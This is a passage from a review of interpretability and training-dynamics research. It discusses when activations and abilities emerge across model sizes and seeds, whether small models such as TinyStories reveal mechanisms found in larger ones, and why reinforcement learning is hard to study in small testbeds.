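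Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, found that activations settled earlier in training in a large model than in small ones. They compared each layer's activations during training with those at the end, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. After a fifth of training, the average for a model with 2.8 billion parameters was 0.8 in the feed-forward layers and 0.7 in attention. For models with 70 and 160 million parameters, it was about 0.5. Early layers settled first at every size, but the small models' later layers kept changing until near the end. Late changes in a small model's activations may therefore not occur in a large model.

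### Abilities that depend on the seed

Tigges and colleagues had one run per size, so they couldn't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the ten seeds now available for each Pythia size up to 410 million parameters. For tasks such as repeating a sequence, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's most probable next token was correct.

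The time when models learned the repetition task varied a lot between seeds, and some seeds of the smaller models never learned it. All ten seeds learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. This qualifies Tigges and colleagues' finding that abilities arrive at similar times in models of different sizes. It doesn't overturn that finding, because Baherwani and colleagues mainly tested single prompts, whereas Tigges and colleagues averaged over 70 to 200. A model can learn a general skill at a predictable time and still get a particular prompt right much earlier or later.

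The study also tested Gopalani and Hu's finding that attention was the bottleneck during a loss plateau in a much smaller, one-layer transformer. Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the first Pythia checkpoint that solved a prompt and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. They had picked these heads for their effect on the same prompt, which makes a strong result more likely, but the experiment still shows that the earlier checkpoint could use the right attention patterns once it had them.

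Baherwani and colleagues then returned to an artificial task to study the cause. The model sees 16 bits and must produce 16 more, each of which indicates whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd. The loss fell in separate drops, one each time the model found the three input bits that determine an output bit. When the researchers biased attention toward the correct bits, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. Adding attention heads also helped, while making each head larger soon stopped helping. Larger language models have more heads, which may explain why they learn such skills earlier. But they also differ in other ways, so testing this explanation requires changing only the number of heads.

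Random variation between training runs can make progress look more sudden than it is. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers of several sizes to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so the split wasn't caused by pass-or-fail scoring.

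Suppose 40 percent of training runs succeed at one model size and 60 percent at the next size up. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36 percent chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like a breakthrough. There is also a 16 percent chance of the reverse, which looks as if increasing the size made the model worse. Neither result would show that the chance of success actually rose by 20 percentage points.

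Zhao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of public language models. Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so they gave the last attention layer and output matrix new random weights, then continued training on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mix, the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it didn't answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25 percent, which is chance level. All the runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored roughly at chance level or better.

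This is weaker evidence about scale than the addition experiments provide. Much of the split concerns whether the model uses the right answer format rather than whether it has learned the answer. The larger model also made five passes over its training data, compared with two for the smaller one, so size alone may not explain the larger model's greater reliability.

### Whether small models contain what matters

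The best argument for small models is that researchers can check explanations of them in ways that are impossible with larger models. They can test a model on every pair of numbers in modular addition, plant a mechanism and see whether a tool finds it, or retrain a model hundreds of times. Even Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition needed revising, so explanations of large models that nobody can check as thoroughly deserve more caution. Researchers can also test ideas from small models in larger ones, as with the attention bottleneck.

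The opposing view is that the important mechanisms may not exist in small models. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one-layer transformers never learned to add longer numbers than they had trained on, however wide they were. Understanding such a network perfectly wouldn't explain how deeper ones do it. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could learn, because otherwise they would have had nothing to compare. Because of this selection, their results can't show how much transfers for harder abilities, which might allow a greater variety of solutions. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow, because larger models may reason in new ways that nobody can yet trace.

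The TinyStories models are a natural test of these positions because they write simple English but are small enough that researchers might hope to describe them completely. In one exchange about this idea, a skeptic doubted that such a description would reveal much about GPT-4. A very wide one-layer model does well on the stories, apparently by combining common pairs and triples of words with somewhat more complicated patterns, so a full explanation might be just a long list of rules of thumb. The reply was that GPT-4, and perhaps human minds, might also be large collections of such rules.

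The one-layer model wrote grammatical sentences but lost track of the plot, while the two-layer model kept its stories much more consistent. Reading these stories made a skeptical participant more interested. The other participant suggested studying models with three or four layers, so that there would be at least one layer between the first and last. Both thought it would be useful to turn a model into readable code with lookup tables and see how much shorter the code was than the model.

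That would be a good experiment, though its implications for GPT-4 would be limited. Finding a short program would prove that ordinary training on text can produce a compact mechanism, but GPT-4 might still contain many things that can't be described so briefly. If the program were nearly as long as the model, researchers would have some reason to doubt that they could ever write a short description of a larger one. Either result would be more informative if the small model wrote consistent stories than if it mostly continued common phrases.

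### What pretraining runs leave out

The experiments in this section concern pretraining or further training on fixed text. Developers also train large models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for good answers or for completing tasks that take many steps. Tigges and colleagues did not study this later training, so their results don't show whether circuits from pretraining survive it.

Reinforcement learning is hard to study in small models because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn much from rewards. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 20-step task in about 12 percent of attempts, while one that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. A small testbed would need shorter tasks, simpler tasks, or rewards for partial progress, any of which could also change what the model learns.

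A reinforcement learning run would also be harder to record and branch. In pretraining, both branches can receive the same batches, but in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own attempts, so the branches soon learn from different examples even if they start with the same tasks and random numbers. A researcher could still replay the run exactly, but the log would have to include every attempt and reward, along with anything the model's actions changed in its environment. To separate the intervention's direct effect from the effect of the new data, the researcher would need another branch that trains on the control's attempts.
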